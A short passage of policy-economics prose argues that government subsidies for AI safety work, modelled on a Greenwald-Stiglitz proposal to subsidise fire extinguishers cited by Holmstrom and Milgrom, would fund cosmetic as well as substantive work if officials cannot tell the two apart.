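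Governments could instead lower the price of prevention. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a proposal by the economists Greenwald and Stiglitz to subsidise fire extinguishers, because homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires. Officials can easily recognise a fire extinguisher, but if they cannot tell substantive AI safety work from cosmetic work, they will subsidise both.
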